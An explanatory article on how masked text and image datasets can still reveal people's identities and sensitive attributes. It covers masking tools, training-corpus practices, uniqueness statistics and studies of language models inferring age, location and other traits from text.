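# Re-identification and sensitive-attribute inference in text and image datasets after phone numbers and emails are masked

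## What masking removes from a dataset and what it leaves

Datasets of text and photographs, many of them copied from the public web, contain a lot of information about private people. Before researchers train an AI model on such a dataset or release it to others, they usually run software that replaces phone numbers, email addresses and similar strings with placeholders. Other software blurs the faces in photographs. Both operations are called masking, and both change only the strings or parts of an image that the software detects. The remaining data still contains traces of people, such as the places and jobs they mention, the way they write, and the house behind them in a photograph. Research on re-identification examines whether these traces can be linked to a person, and research on attribute inference examines what else they reveal, such as ethnicity, sexual orientation, health or income.

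### An example post

Suppose a woman posts this on a neighbourhood forum, with a photograph of herself on her porch. The woman, her town and her phone number are invented.

> Looking for someone to repair our porch steps in Alder Falls, photo attached. I've been a children's nurse for twelve years and I'm no use with a hammer, and my wife is worse. Please call 207-555-0142 after six. If my grandmother picks up, she mostly speaks Armenian, so just say my name. Thanks, Nora Bell

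A fairly thorough masking program turns it into this:

> Looking for someone to repair our porch steps in Alder Falls, photo attached. I've been a children's nurse for twelve years and I'm no use with a hammer, and my wife is worse. Please call [PHONE] after six. If my grandmother picks up, she mostly speaks Armenian, so just say my name. Thanks, [NAME]

A blur now covers Nora's face in the photograph, but the porch, her build and clothes, and any visible part of the street are unchanged.

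The phone number and full name are direct identifiers, which point to one person by themselves. Email addresses and passport numbers are also direct identifiers. The town, the job and the twelve years in it are indirect identifiers. Many people live in Alder Falls or work as children's nurses, but far fewer do both, and each additional fact narrows the group further.

Some facts are also sensitive attributes, meaning that their exposure can harm the person. The grandmother's Armenian suggests Nora's ethnicity. The masked post never states Nora's sexual orientation, but a reader can infer it by combining the text, which mentions a wife, with the photograph, which shows a woman. There is no agreed list of sensitive facts. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), which evaluates methods for cleaning text, sorts statements from chatbot conversations into sixteen categories, including sexual orientation,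 nationality, health, spouse, location and pets.

An outsider can try to re-identify the masked post or infer attributes from it. Re-identification means linking the post to Nora. This requires auxiliary information, which is outside knowledge to match against the post, such as a clinic's staff page or a wedding notice in the local paper. Once the link is made, everything in the post is tied to her name. Attribute inference means working out a fact that the post does not state. A program can conclude that the author is probably of Armenian descent, married to a woman and living on a nurse's salary without finding out who she is.

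Data are pseudonymised when someone has removed or replaced the direct identifiers but other information could still link a record to its subject. They are anonymous only if no one can identify the people in them by any means reasonably likely to be used, a test with a long legal history. Nora's masked post is pseudonymised at best.

Engineering documents mostly use the term "personally identifiable information", or PII, which has a broad standard definition. *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking* (Acharya and Shrestha, 2025) uses the definition from NIST, the US standards institute, which covers names and numbers but also anything "linked or linkable to an individual", such as medical, educational, financial and employment information. By that definition, Nora's twelve years of nursing are PII just as her phone number is, although masking software looks for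 a much shorter list of items.

People were being re-identified from data without names well before large language models existed. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data without names by matching it against the voter list for Cambridge. In 2000 she estimated from US census data that date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code together single out 87% of Americans (Philippe Golle's recalculation in 2006 gave 63%). In August 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each user name. Within days reporters at *The New York Times* had traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, partly because she had searched for things in her town and for people with her surname. Two months later Netflix released 100 million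 film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of the records. They also matched two subscribers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. A woman who had not come out as a lesbian sued Netflix in 2009, fearing what her ratings would reveal, and the company dropped its plans for a second contest the next year.

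### How software masks text

Masking software first has to find the strings to mask. When a type of string has a regular format, engineers describe it with a pattern called a regular expression, or regex, and the software flags all text that matches. An email address, for example, is a run of characters, an @ sign and a domain, and an American phone number is ten digits in groups of three, three and four. Some numbers can also be checked with arithmetic. The last digit of a credit card number is calculated from the others, so the software can rule out most sixteen-digit strings that are not card numbers.

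Names don't follow a fixed pattern the way phone numbers and emails do. "Bell" is a surname at the end of Nora's post but an object on a door in somebody else's. Engineers therefore use named-entity recognition (NER), software that labels spans of text as names, places, organisations and similar categories. It learns from hand-labelled examples and relies on the surrounding words. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tests NER in a small workflow that turns résumés into profiles. Patterns alone caught 88.9% of the personal details but missed every name that the programmers had not supplied in advance. All three designs with NER caught every personal detail in that test. They also kept every business term, which the paper reasonably counts as a success, since a résumé is of little use without those terms.

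Microsoft's free tool Presidio, which descriptions of training data often mention, combines both methods. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on keeping personal data out of automated payments, describes how it works. One component searches a text and lists its findings, each with a type, a start and end position, and a confidence score. A pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0, depending on whether a checksum confirms it, and a name scores between 0 and 1. The scores are rough weights, not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the text is a name. The operator sets a minimum score, the program discards findings below it, and a second component replaces the text of the rest. A higher minimum means that fewer ordinary words are replaced by mistake, but more names stay in the text.

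Some newer detectors are small language models. OpenAI's privacy-filter, for example, labels each token (a word or piece of a word) as the beginning, middle or end of a personal detail, as a whole detail, or as none of these. Its labels cover eight categories of personal detail, according to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026).

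Detected identifiers can be replaced with placeholders or realistic fakes. A placeholder like [PHONE] is simple and shows that something was removed, but it leaves odd text behind, and a model trained on enough of it may learn to write placeholders itself. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) chose fakes for CuratorKIT, their software library for preparing training data, because replacing a name with a placeholder damages the structure of a document. Presidio finds the name, a program called Faker generates a false one, and a lookup table gives the same person the same false name throughout a record. The library clears the table before the next record so that nobody can follow a pseudonym across the dataset.

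*TIDES* (2026), a dataset of team conversations in English and Korean, also needed consistent pseudonyms because it was made for studying how people in a group relate to one another. Its software first links names that refer to the same person, such as "Mary" and "MJ", then assigns gender-neutral pseudonyms such as Alex or Jordan. This removes one easy clue to a speaker's sex, but other clues remain in what people say.

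By default, CuratorKIT masks names, email and IP addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and several kinds of financial number. It does not mask locations, such as Alder Falls, or dates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues left dates out deliberately because contracts lose much of their meaning without them. A separate setting for clinical and legal text masks both locations and dates.

### What the builders of large corpora mask

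People who build the very large text collections, or corpora, used to train language models generally mask less than was masked in the version of Nora's post that ends with [NAME].

SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company, trained its model A.X K2 on about 8.5 trillion tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (August 2026) describes a masking step for the text that the company collected itself. This step mainly targets email addresses and numeric identifiers such as phone numbers, and replaces each one with a placeholder for its type so that the rest of the document stays usable. The company used public datasets as distributed, on the grounds that "their publishers already apply their own PII handling".

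Whether that is good enough depends on the publisher. One of the public datasets in A.X K2 is FineWeb2, a collection of web pages in more than a thousand languages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which documents its English predecessor, lists email addresses and public IP addresses, which identify internet connections, as the two targets for masking. FineWeb2 masks the same two, and *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another model whose developers used FineWeb2, warns that names and phone numbers may remain. The FineWeb2 team considered using patterns to detect phone numbers but decided against it because they flagged too much other text. So Nora's number would be masked if SK Telecom had copied the forum itself, but not if the page had come from FineWeb2.

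A.X K2 relies most on a corpus from NVIDIA for English web text. In the notes to one of its own models, NVIDIA describes scans for "certain categories of personal information", again giving email addresses and phone numbers as examples. It evaluated the scans on 3,000 samples from each dataset.

Other open corpora differ in detail:

- Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, used patterns and Presidio on 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. They replaced email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, credit card numbers, bank account numbers and web addresses with generic stand-ins.
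- *Common Corpus* (2025), a multilingual collection of about two trillion tokens, has nearly the same list without the credit cards, and its makers put in realistic invented values.
- The team behind the Swiss model Apertus masked email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, according to *Apertus* (2025), and left mathematics and computer code alone because the patterns misfire so often there.

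None of these documents lists names, towns, jobs or relatives among its targets. The Apertus rules would leave Nora's post unchanged, including the phone number.

Gienapp and colleagues call their own masking "surface-level modifications" that offer limited security. They are less worried about this because newspapers and cultural works, largely historical, make up 82% of their tokens. That defence is fair for old newspapers, but it would not apply to a corpus of recent forum posts.

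The strongest objection to masking names is probably that it makes a corpus less useful. A corpus without names is a poor source on history, science or the news, and software that masks Nora Bell has no simple way to leave Marie Curie unmasked. Computing time seems to be a smaller obstacle. The fastest design with NER in *Redacting Personal Data* took about 13 milliseconds per document. At that speed, a single processor would get through FineWeb2's roughly five billion documents in a little over two years, and a thousand processors would take less than a day. The true figure would be higher, because web pages are often longer than résumés and good NER does not exist for a thousand languages.

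An older habit is to assess risk one string at a time. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) classified personal information by type and level of risk, using definitions from several countries. They then searched two widely used corpora for some of the highest-risk items, such as email addresses and credit card numbers. Those strings are dangerous on their own, but the risk in "children's nurse" depends on what appears next to it, which a list of string types doesn't capture.

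*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a filter that removes whole documents from a set of PDFs crawled mainly from academic sites. A language model checks the first page for information such as government IDs or login details, and for medical, location, employment or similar facts linked to a particular person. A smaller model then classifies the document by type. The rule depends on whether that type of document is meant for the public, because the same name and employer are harmless on a conference paper but private on a bank statement. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs that reached it and left 148 million.

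This comes closer to the NIST definition than any list of patterns does. It probably wouldn't protect Nora, though, because a post on an open forum is meant for the public. The team used the filter on its PDFs, which supply 13.6% of the tokens in the main training mix. Web pages supply 76.1%.

### What masking achieves, and where it misses its own targets

Masking contact details is worth doing because nobody can use the masked post to ring Nora, or harvest a dataset like that for numbers to spam. It also limits what a model can repeat. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce passages from its training data word for word, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. *Apertus* gives preventing this kind of memorisation as its reason for masking. A model cannot memorise a number from a page where a placeholder has replaced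 it, although it may still memorise the number from an unmasked copy elsewhere in the data.

Masking software can remove nearly all email addresses. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, found placeholders in 3.74% of the sampled documents and a surviving email address in 0.009%, or about one document with a leftover address for every 400 with a placeholder. The auditors call the anonymisation "close to complete", which is true of the strings that FineWeb2's makers set out to remove.

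Phone numbers are harder to detect because people write them in so many ways. The standard American pattern matches 207-555-0142 but not "two oh seven, 555, oh one four two", and it can also miss numbers with looser spacing or foreign formats. People who spell out their numbers on forums often do so to hide them from spammers' software, which also hides them from masking software. *Common Corpus* reports that Presidio's standard settings found only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers. Adding patterns for other formats raised this to 85%, which still misses about one such text in seven.

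Looser patterns catch more phone numbers, but they also catch more strings of digits that aren't phone numbers, such as those in order codes, measurements and program code. For the Korean conversations in *TIDES*, an early pattern-based approach had a false-positive rate of 91%. *TIDES* switched to a language model that took context into account, and people still had to make 375 corrections by hand. A corpus of billions of pages can't be corrected by hand, so its builders have to choose between a strict pattern that misses real numbers and a loose one that damages ordinary text. FineWeb2 faced that choice and left phone numbers unmasked.

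Named-entity recognition (NER) can also miss nicknames, misspellings and online handles. Acharya and Shrestha trained two language models to mask personal details and found that both were less accurate on live chat messages than on clean test sentences. They also checked a popular training set of about 30,000 texts for such models and found 1,150 unmasked personal details in the "correct" answers, including 558 email addresses and 198 phone numbers. A model trained on those answers without corrections learns to sometimes leave email addresses unmasked.

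## How ordinary facts single out one person

The facts left in Nora's masked post narrow the group of people who could have written it. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of that group as k = n × p, where n is the population and p is the probability that a person in it matches all of those facts.

Suppose Alder Falls has 90,000 residents and 1 in 1,000 is a children's nurse, which makes 90 nurses. If 1 in 10 of those nurses has twelve years' service, that leaves nine. If 1 in 20 residents is of Armenian descent, a twentieth of nine is 0.45. Since we already know Nora fits, 0.45 is the expected number of other people who fit. Including her marriage to a woman would shrink the group further.

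An expected number below one doesn't prove that Nora is alone. When many people each have a tiny chance of fitting, the number who do fit roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. With a mean of 0.45, there is a 64% chance that nobody else fits and a 29% chance that exactly one other person does. Someone who lists everyone who fits and picks one at random is always right in the first case and right half the time in the second. Averaged over all the possible cases, the chance of a correct guess is

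(1 − e^(−λ)) / λ

where λ is the expected number of other people and e is about 2.718. For Nora it is about 80%.

### The same sum in bits

Researchers often express this narrowing in bits. One bit of information halves the group, two bits quarter it, and a fact that 1 person in 1,000 shares is worth about 10 bits, because halving a group ten times leaves about a thousandth of it. The United States has about 340 million people, which is a little over 2 multiplied by itself 28 times, so about 28 bits single out one American. Multiplying shares is the same as adding bits:

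| Fact | Share | People expected to fit so far | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Alder Falls | 1 in 3,800 Americans | 90,000 | 11.9 |
| Children's nurse | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 10.0 |
| Twelve years' service | 1 in 10 | 9 | 3.3 |
| Armenian descent | 1 in 20 | 0.45 | 4.3 |

The total is 29.5 bits, slightly more than is needed to single out Nora. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* gives 29.7 bits for ZIP code (the US postal code), sex and date of birth together, the three facts that Sweeney used to find Governor Weld. Four casual remarks on a forum can therefore narrow the population about as far as those three facts.

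### Facts that go together

These facts are often related, but the calculations above treat them as independent. People follow their relatives into jobs, and hospitals recruit from particular communities. If 1 in 5 of the town's long-serving children's nurses is of Armenian descent, instead of 1 in 20, λ rises from 0.45 to 1.8 and the chance of a correct guess falls from 80% to about 46%.

Language models make this mistake too. Zheng and colleagues asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many people matched the details in a post by someone who mentioned being autistic and having social anxiety. The model used 10%, the rate of social anxiety in the general population, although the rate among autistic people is about 50%. That error alone made the estimate too small by a factor of about five.

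Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, defend the independence assumption as cautious because it tends to underestimate how many people share a set of facts, and so overstate the risk. That holds when the facts tend to occur together, but not when they seldom do. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, point out that a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to identify than a 50-year-old male one. Multiplying the separate shares of women, 30-year-olds and chief executives would overestimate how many people match her description, and so understate her risk.

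### Setting a minimum group size

A publisher with a table of records can set a minimum group size instead of relying on estimates. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its indirect identifiers with at least k − 1 others. With k = 5, an outsider who knows all of a person's indirect identifiers finds at least five matching records, so a random guess among them is right at most one time in five. According to Krčo and colleagues, the UK's standard for health data sets the minimum at five.

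A guaranteed minimum group size is stricter than an average one. If four other people are expected to match a person's details, the formula gives about a 25% chance of identifying them, because the group will sometimes be smaller than five.

Publishers usually reach the minimum by generalising, which means replacing exact values with broader ones. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, shows how much this can help. Golle used the 2000 US census to estimate the share of Americans who are the only person with their combination of sex, location and birth information:

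| Birth information | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Day, month and year | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Dropping the day and month of birth almost eliminates unique combinations, but it doesn't always protect what the records contain. If all five people who share a combination have the same diagnosis, an outsider learns the diagnosis without knowing which record belongs to whom.

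### Estimating the chance from a sample

Most releases cover only part of a population, so their publishers can argue that a matching record may belong to someone else. Suppose an insurer publishes 1,000 records from its 100,000 Californian customers, and an employer finds exactly one that fits an employee. The insurer can reply that the employee may be among the 99,000 customers it left out. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) use this example in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, then calculate how good this defence is.

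Their measure, which they call correctness, is the probability that a match is right in the whole population:

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (n × p)

For a rare combination in a large population, this becomes the formula used for Nora, with λ equal to n × p. It is hard to estimate p by counting, because most detailed combinations appear once or not at all in a small sample. Rocher and colleagues instead estimate how common each value is, such as each age or occupation, and how strongly each pair of attributes goes together. Fifteen attributes require only 105 pairwise estimates. A function called a Gaussian copula then joins all these estimates into one distribution, which gives a probability even for combinations missing from the sample.

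The method rests on three assumptions:

- Each record is an independent draw from the same population. Twins who live together break this one.
- The sample is random, or carries weights that make it resemble the population. Hospital patients are not a random sample, so Rocher and colleagues suggest fitting the model to census data first and then applying it to the hospital's records.
- Pairwise links are enough. A pattern that appears only when three attributes combine is lost.

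Rocher and colleagues tested the method on 210 populations built from census and survey data. Using 1% samples, they estimated the share of unique people with an average error of 4.1 percentage points. Among the records that the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 7% were not.

They also returned to the Weld case. They estimated from his ZIP code, sex and date of birth that there was a 58% chance he was unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney's match was correct. If the hospital data had also listed his five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. With fifteen demographic attributes, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. This seriously weakens the insurer's defence, although an outsider would have to know all fifteen attributes to use them.

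The share of correct matches also falls as the number of candidates grows, and the average number of bits is not enough to predict how fast. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) model this decline in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. A technique that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 might be right only 21% of the time among 10,000. The popular rule that 33 bits identify anyone on Earth works for the facts about one person, but applying it to a dataset's average assumes that values are evenly spread. In their model, an average of 40 bits could identify 99% of the world's population or only 45%, depending on how uneven the values are, because a few people with extremely rare values can raise the average while everyone else remains hard to tell apart.

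### Why text is harder to protect than a table

To make a table k-anonymous, the publisher must decide in advance which columns an outsider might know. Forum posts have no columns, and nobody can list beforehand every identifying fact they might contain. One person mentions her grandmother's language, another a three-legged dog, and a third a cousin's trial. Many such facts appear only once in a corpus, so there are no similar posts to group them with. Generalising them until they matched would remove most of what people wrote.

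Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, made much the same argument about Netflix ratings. A ratings table has a column for each film, but each subscriber fills in only a tiny fraction of them, and different outsiders might know about any of those ratings. Keeping only the popular films wouldn't preserve the data either, since unpopular items together make up most of the entries in datasets like this. Ninety percent of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most-rated.

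Li and colleagues found the same kind of gap in conversations with chatbots. They collected 166 real queries in which people disclosed something about themselves, then ran an NVIDIA detector that looks for names, emails, companies and locations. Some of the queries contained none of these.

Zheng and colleagues have tried to calculate k for such texts directly with a method called BRANCH. A language model picks out the personal facts whose frequency it can plausibly estimate, orders them and identifies which depend on which. It turns each fact into a question, such as what percentage of a town's technology workers are mothers, and estimates the answer from the population statistics it has learned. A program then multiplies the answers.

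On the test texts, Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, the best version of BRANCH came within a factor of five of the reference value 73% of the time. That is a loose standard when k is small, since a true value of 5 could be estimated as 1 or 25. BRANCH still did far better than some alternatives. Without it, o3-mini once estimated 2.5 million matching people for a post that fitted only one. The reference values were also estimates, made with a procedure that was off by 22% on average when the annotators used it on groups of known size. Li and colleagues, who built a cheaper version of BRANCH, warn that its answers are not calibrated against real population statistics. Such estimates can help identify risky posts, but they are weak evidence that a post is safe.

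### Matching when some facts are wrong

Strict narrowing fails if the outsider has one fact wrong. A former colleague who remembers Nora as having ten years' service would filter her out. Narayanan and Shmatikov avoided this problem by scoring every record instead of eliminating the ones that don't fit. For each fact that the outsider knows, a record gains points if it agrees, and an error costs only the points for that fact. The weight of a fact is

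1 / log(number of people who share it)

so rare facts count for more. A film that 100 subscribers rated has two and a half times the weight of one that 100,000 rated.

Narayanan and Shmatikov accepted the highest-scoring record as a match only if its score beat the second-best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. This guards against naming the wrong person when the right one isn't in the data. To test this, they deleted the target's record and ran the program again, and it usually found no match.

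Two film ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough to single out 68% of Netflix subscribers. Without dates, six correct ratings out of eight singled out 84%, provided the films were outside the 500 most-rated. A much smaller test, on a few dozen IMDb users, found two matches. These scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidates, which is very convincing but doesn't show how many IMDb users someone could find this way. Ratings are also easier to compare than forum posts, which someone has to read and turn into facts first.

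### Unique on paper, and findable in practice

The best-known estimate in this field, that ZIP code, sex and date of birth single out 87% of people in the United States, is probably too high. It comes from Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), which used 1990 census data. Golle estimated 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not definitely explain the difference from Sweeney's figure, but suspected that part of it came from the coarse age data available by ZIP code in 1990.

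Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of it. For each age band in each ZIP code, Sweeney compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. If there were no more residents than combinations, she counted all the residents as likely to be unique. Ages 19 to 24 have 4,380 combinations, so if a ZIP code had 4,380 residents in that band, all of them would count as likely to be unique. If birthdays fall at random, only about 37% of those residents would have a combination to themselves. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a later page from Sweeney's project, describes the 87% as a maximum.

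Golle used a better method, assuming that birthdays are spread evenly over the year and calculating how many people would share theirs with no one else. The lower figure isn't very reassuring, though. When Golle used counties instead of ZIP codes, only 14.8% of people were unique, but 43.6% were in groups of five or fewer.

A more serious objection is that a unique combination identifies nobody until someone connects it to a name. Barth-Jones made this objection to Sweeney's most famous match in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012). Sweeney's voter list for Cambridge had 54,805 names, but nearly 100,000 people lived there, according to Techdirt's *Protected To Death* (2012). A man who wasn't registered to vote could have shared Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Barth-Jones calls the belief in a complete list "the myth of the perfect population register".

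Incomplete lists protect people mostly because they leave some people out. Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data* puts the usual gap in US voter rolls at 30%. Suppose an outsider had a list that covered all the facts in Nora's post but left out a random 30% of Alder Falls residents. With λ at 0.45, the chance of finding Nora would drop from 80% to 60%. But if at least one person on the list matched the post, the outsider's guess would still be right 77% of the time.

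Sweeney's team examined the profiles of 1,130 volunteers in a public genetics project, of whom about 579 had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The team identified 241 of those 579 by name, or 42%, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). The project confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, counting nicknames and variants.

No public register lists nurses by their grandmothers' languages, so a stranger would have to piece Nora's identity together from several sources, while her coworkers could identify her from what they already know. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about their own estimates. A k of 1 means that someone who already knows the author's circumstances, such as a friend, could identify the author, not that anyone on the internet could.

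## How language models infer sensitive attributes from text

A stranger can learn things about Nora from the masked post without ever learning her name. People's backgrounds and circumstances affect what they write about and which words they use, so a reader who knows these patterns can infer things about an author from the text. Large language models have learned many of these patterns from their training text and can apply them to thousands of authors in an hour.

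### Why a hidden attribute survives masking

Suppose 5% of a forum's users belong to some minority, and an outsider wants to know whether one particular author does. Before the outsider reads anything, the odds are 1 to 19. Each cue in the author's posts then multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the cue is among members of the group divided by how common it is among everyone else:

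odds after reading = odds before reading × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

A phone number has a ratio of about 1, because members of the group are no more likely than anyone else to have a number ending in 0142, so masking it doesn't change the odds. Ordinary words do change them, such as the name of a dish, a holiday or a slang term. If an author's posts contain ten cues that are each twice as common in the group, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 1,024 to 19, a probability of 98%. Deleting two of the ten cues lowers the probability only to 93%.

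The 98% figure is too high because real cues overlap, just as jobs and ancestry can. Overlap also makes masking less effective. Someone who mentions one Armenian dish is likely to mention another, so if one is deleted, the other still provides much of the same information.

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed that classifiers could distinguish Black patients from White patients using nursing notes with explicit mentions of race removed. The notes covered nearly 58,000 patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. The researchers deleted words such as "Black", "Caucasian" and "African-American", and from the New York notes they also deleted area codes and neighbourhoods that hinted at race. The best classifier rated a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New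 York, compared with 50% for guessing. A group of 42 physicians couldn't tell patients' race from the redacted notes. When the researchers also removed the strongest remaining predictors from the Boston notes, the classifier still did well above chance.

Some of the cues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia, which is more common in Black patients. Others came from the way nurses wrote. Mentions of bruising, redness and paleness pointed to White patients, and in one case, describing the family as "loving and caring" changed a model's answer from Black to White. Someone checking the notes for personal information probably wouldn't delete that phrase.

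### From a few words to an attribute

Sometimes a text nearly states a sensitive attribute. Someone who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at age six was born in 1962 or 1963. "My wife" nearly states the author's sexual orientation, but only if the reader knows the author's gender, which Nora's text alone doesn't settle. If 90% of children's nurses are women, and 2% of the women and 60% of the men have a wife, then about two women and six men in every 100 nurses could have written "my wife", so the author is probably a man. Nora's photograph reverses that conclusion, as would another post mentioning that she was pregnant.

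Other inferences depend on knowing something about the world. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, recognised this as a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Mentioning a festival that only one town holds would also reveal the town, even if masking software had removed its name. In another example, a Swiss student mentions having had to do "RS" before university. RS is basic military training, which is compulsory only for men, so the remark suggests that the student is male.

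Often no single word is decisive. Staab and colleagues include a rant about seats on public transport, full of words like "la", "leh" and "kaypoh", with a mention of hawker centres. People in Malaysia use many of the same words, but together they point to Singapore. Food, slang and working hours can add up like this too. (Habits of phrasing can also show that two texts have the same author, which is a separate problem.)

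### The first large test

Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums where people tend to mention personal details. They read the comments and labelled eight attributes where they could: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They also rated how certain they were of each label and how hard it was to work out. They could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine for the hardest cases. The nine language models tested saw only the comments and their dates, and gave three guesses for each attribute, most likely first.

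GPT-4 did best, with a correct first guess for 85.5% of the labels and a correct answer among its three guesses for 95.2%. First-guess accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. Two people had spent a week, or 112 hours in total, on the labelling, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The savings are probably more important than the accuracy, because a patient reader could always have profiled one person this way, but few people could have afforded to profile a whole forum.

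GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy covers only the 1,066 facts for which the labellers had found a clue and felt reasonably sure of the answer, out of a possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). It therefore cannot be taken as GPT-4's accuracy in inferring a random Reddit user's income or age. The labels were also the researchers' judgements, which they did not check with the Reddit users. A second labeller checked about a quarter of the data and agreed with 222 of 246 labels. In a separate test on tweets by 1,900 people whose gender was on record, GPT-4 got the gender right for about 90%.

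Staab and colleagues then masked the comments with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service. They set it to delete places, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers, sums of money and people, including words like "husband". This is much stricter than the masking in any of the large training corpora. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, although the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place. The effect depended on how hard the labellers had found each attribute:

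| Difficulty for human labellers | Original text | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking helped most at level 1, where people had more or less stated the fact. It also helped at level 4, where the labellers often had to look up something like a local event, because the tool could detect the event's name. It helped much less at level 3, where the attribute had to be inferred from ordinary words. Level 5 had only 13 labels, so the drop there was a single answer. Krčo and colleagues later found the same weakness in most of the anonymisation tools they tried, and Staab's group went on to build an anonymiser that rewrites a text until a language model can no longer guess the attributes.

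### Newer tests

The Reddit comments were too personal to release, so other researchers couldn't repeat the test on them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues made a substitute called SynthPAI (*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, 2024). They used GPT-4 to invent 300 people, then had language models play those people in 103 discussion threads, producing 7,823 comments. The models were told to write in character without stating their personal details outright. Volunteers asked whether a comment was real or synthetic were right only 51.9% of the time.

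GPT-4 again had the highest accuracy, 76%, this time among 18 models. It still got about half of the locations right after the text was masked with the Azure tool. The lower overall score makes sense because real people sometimes say where they live or how old they are, while the invented people were written not to.

SynthPAI also gives a rough check on the earlier study's labels. The attributes of its invented people are known, and human readers labeled them correctly from the comments 83% of the time. If the Reddit labels were about as reliable, some of the GPT-4 answers scored as correct there matched human mistakes. One drawback of synthetic data is that a model writing as a plumber or a pensioner from a short profile may rely on stereotypes, which another model will then use to guess the profile.

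Staab's and Yukhymenko's teams both found that larger models were better at inferring sensitive attributes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that this generally holds within a family of models but not between families. For example, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 outperformed Alibaba's larger Qwen3-14B.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested the more recent GPT-5.4. They had a model play people from 240 US health survey profiles in chats about their troubles, with instructions to treat personal details as private. GPT-5.4 then tried to recover 21 attributes from each chat. It found evidence for about nine per chat, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of those. For mental health conditions, it was right in 94.9% of the chats where it guessed, but this is less impressive because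 mental health was the subject of the conversation. The simulated users also revealed more about their mental health than people do in transcripts of real counselling sessions, but less about their age and sex.

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had limited ability to infer personal attributes from a single short post. The study used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had described themselves in a survey. The models it tested saw one post at a time, and the posts averaged 92 characters. Claude identified gender correctly 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always answering "female". For political ideology, it was right 35% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. For age, income, education, marital status, religiosity and party,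 it did no better than always choosing the most common category.

These findings are compatible because the studies tested different things. Staab's team gave the models everything a person had written in the selected forums and counted only the attributes for which a human had seen a clue, whereas Pagan's team used whatever people happened to post. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much of one person's text stays together. A publisher who replaces each username with a consistent number, as AOL did with its searches, still lets a model read each author's full history.

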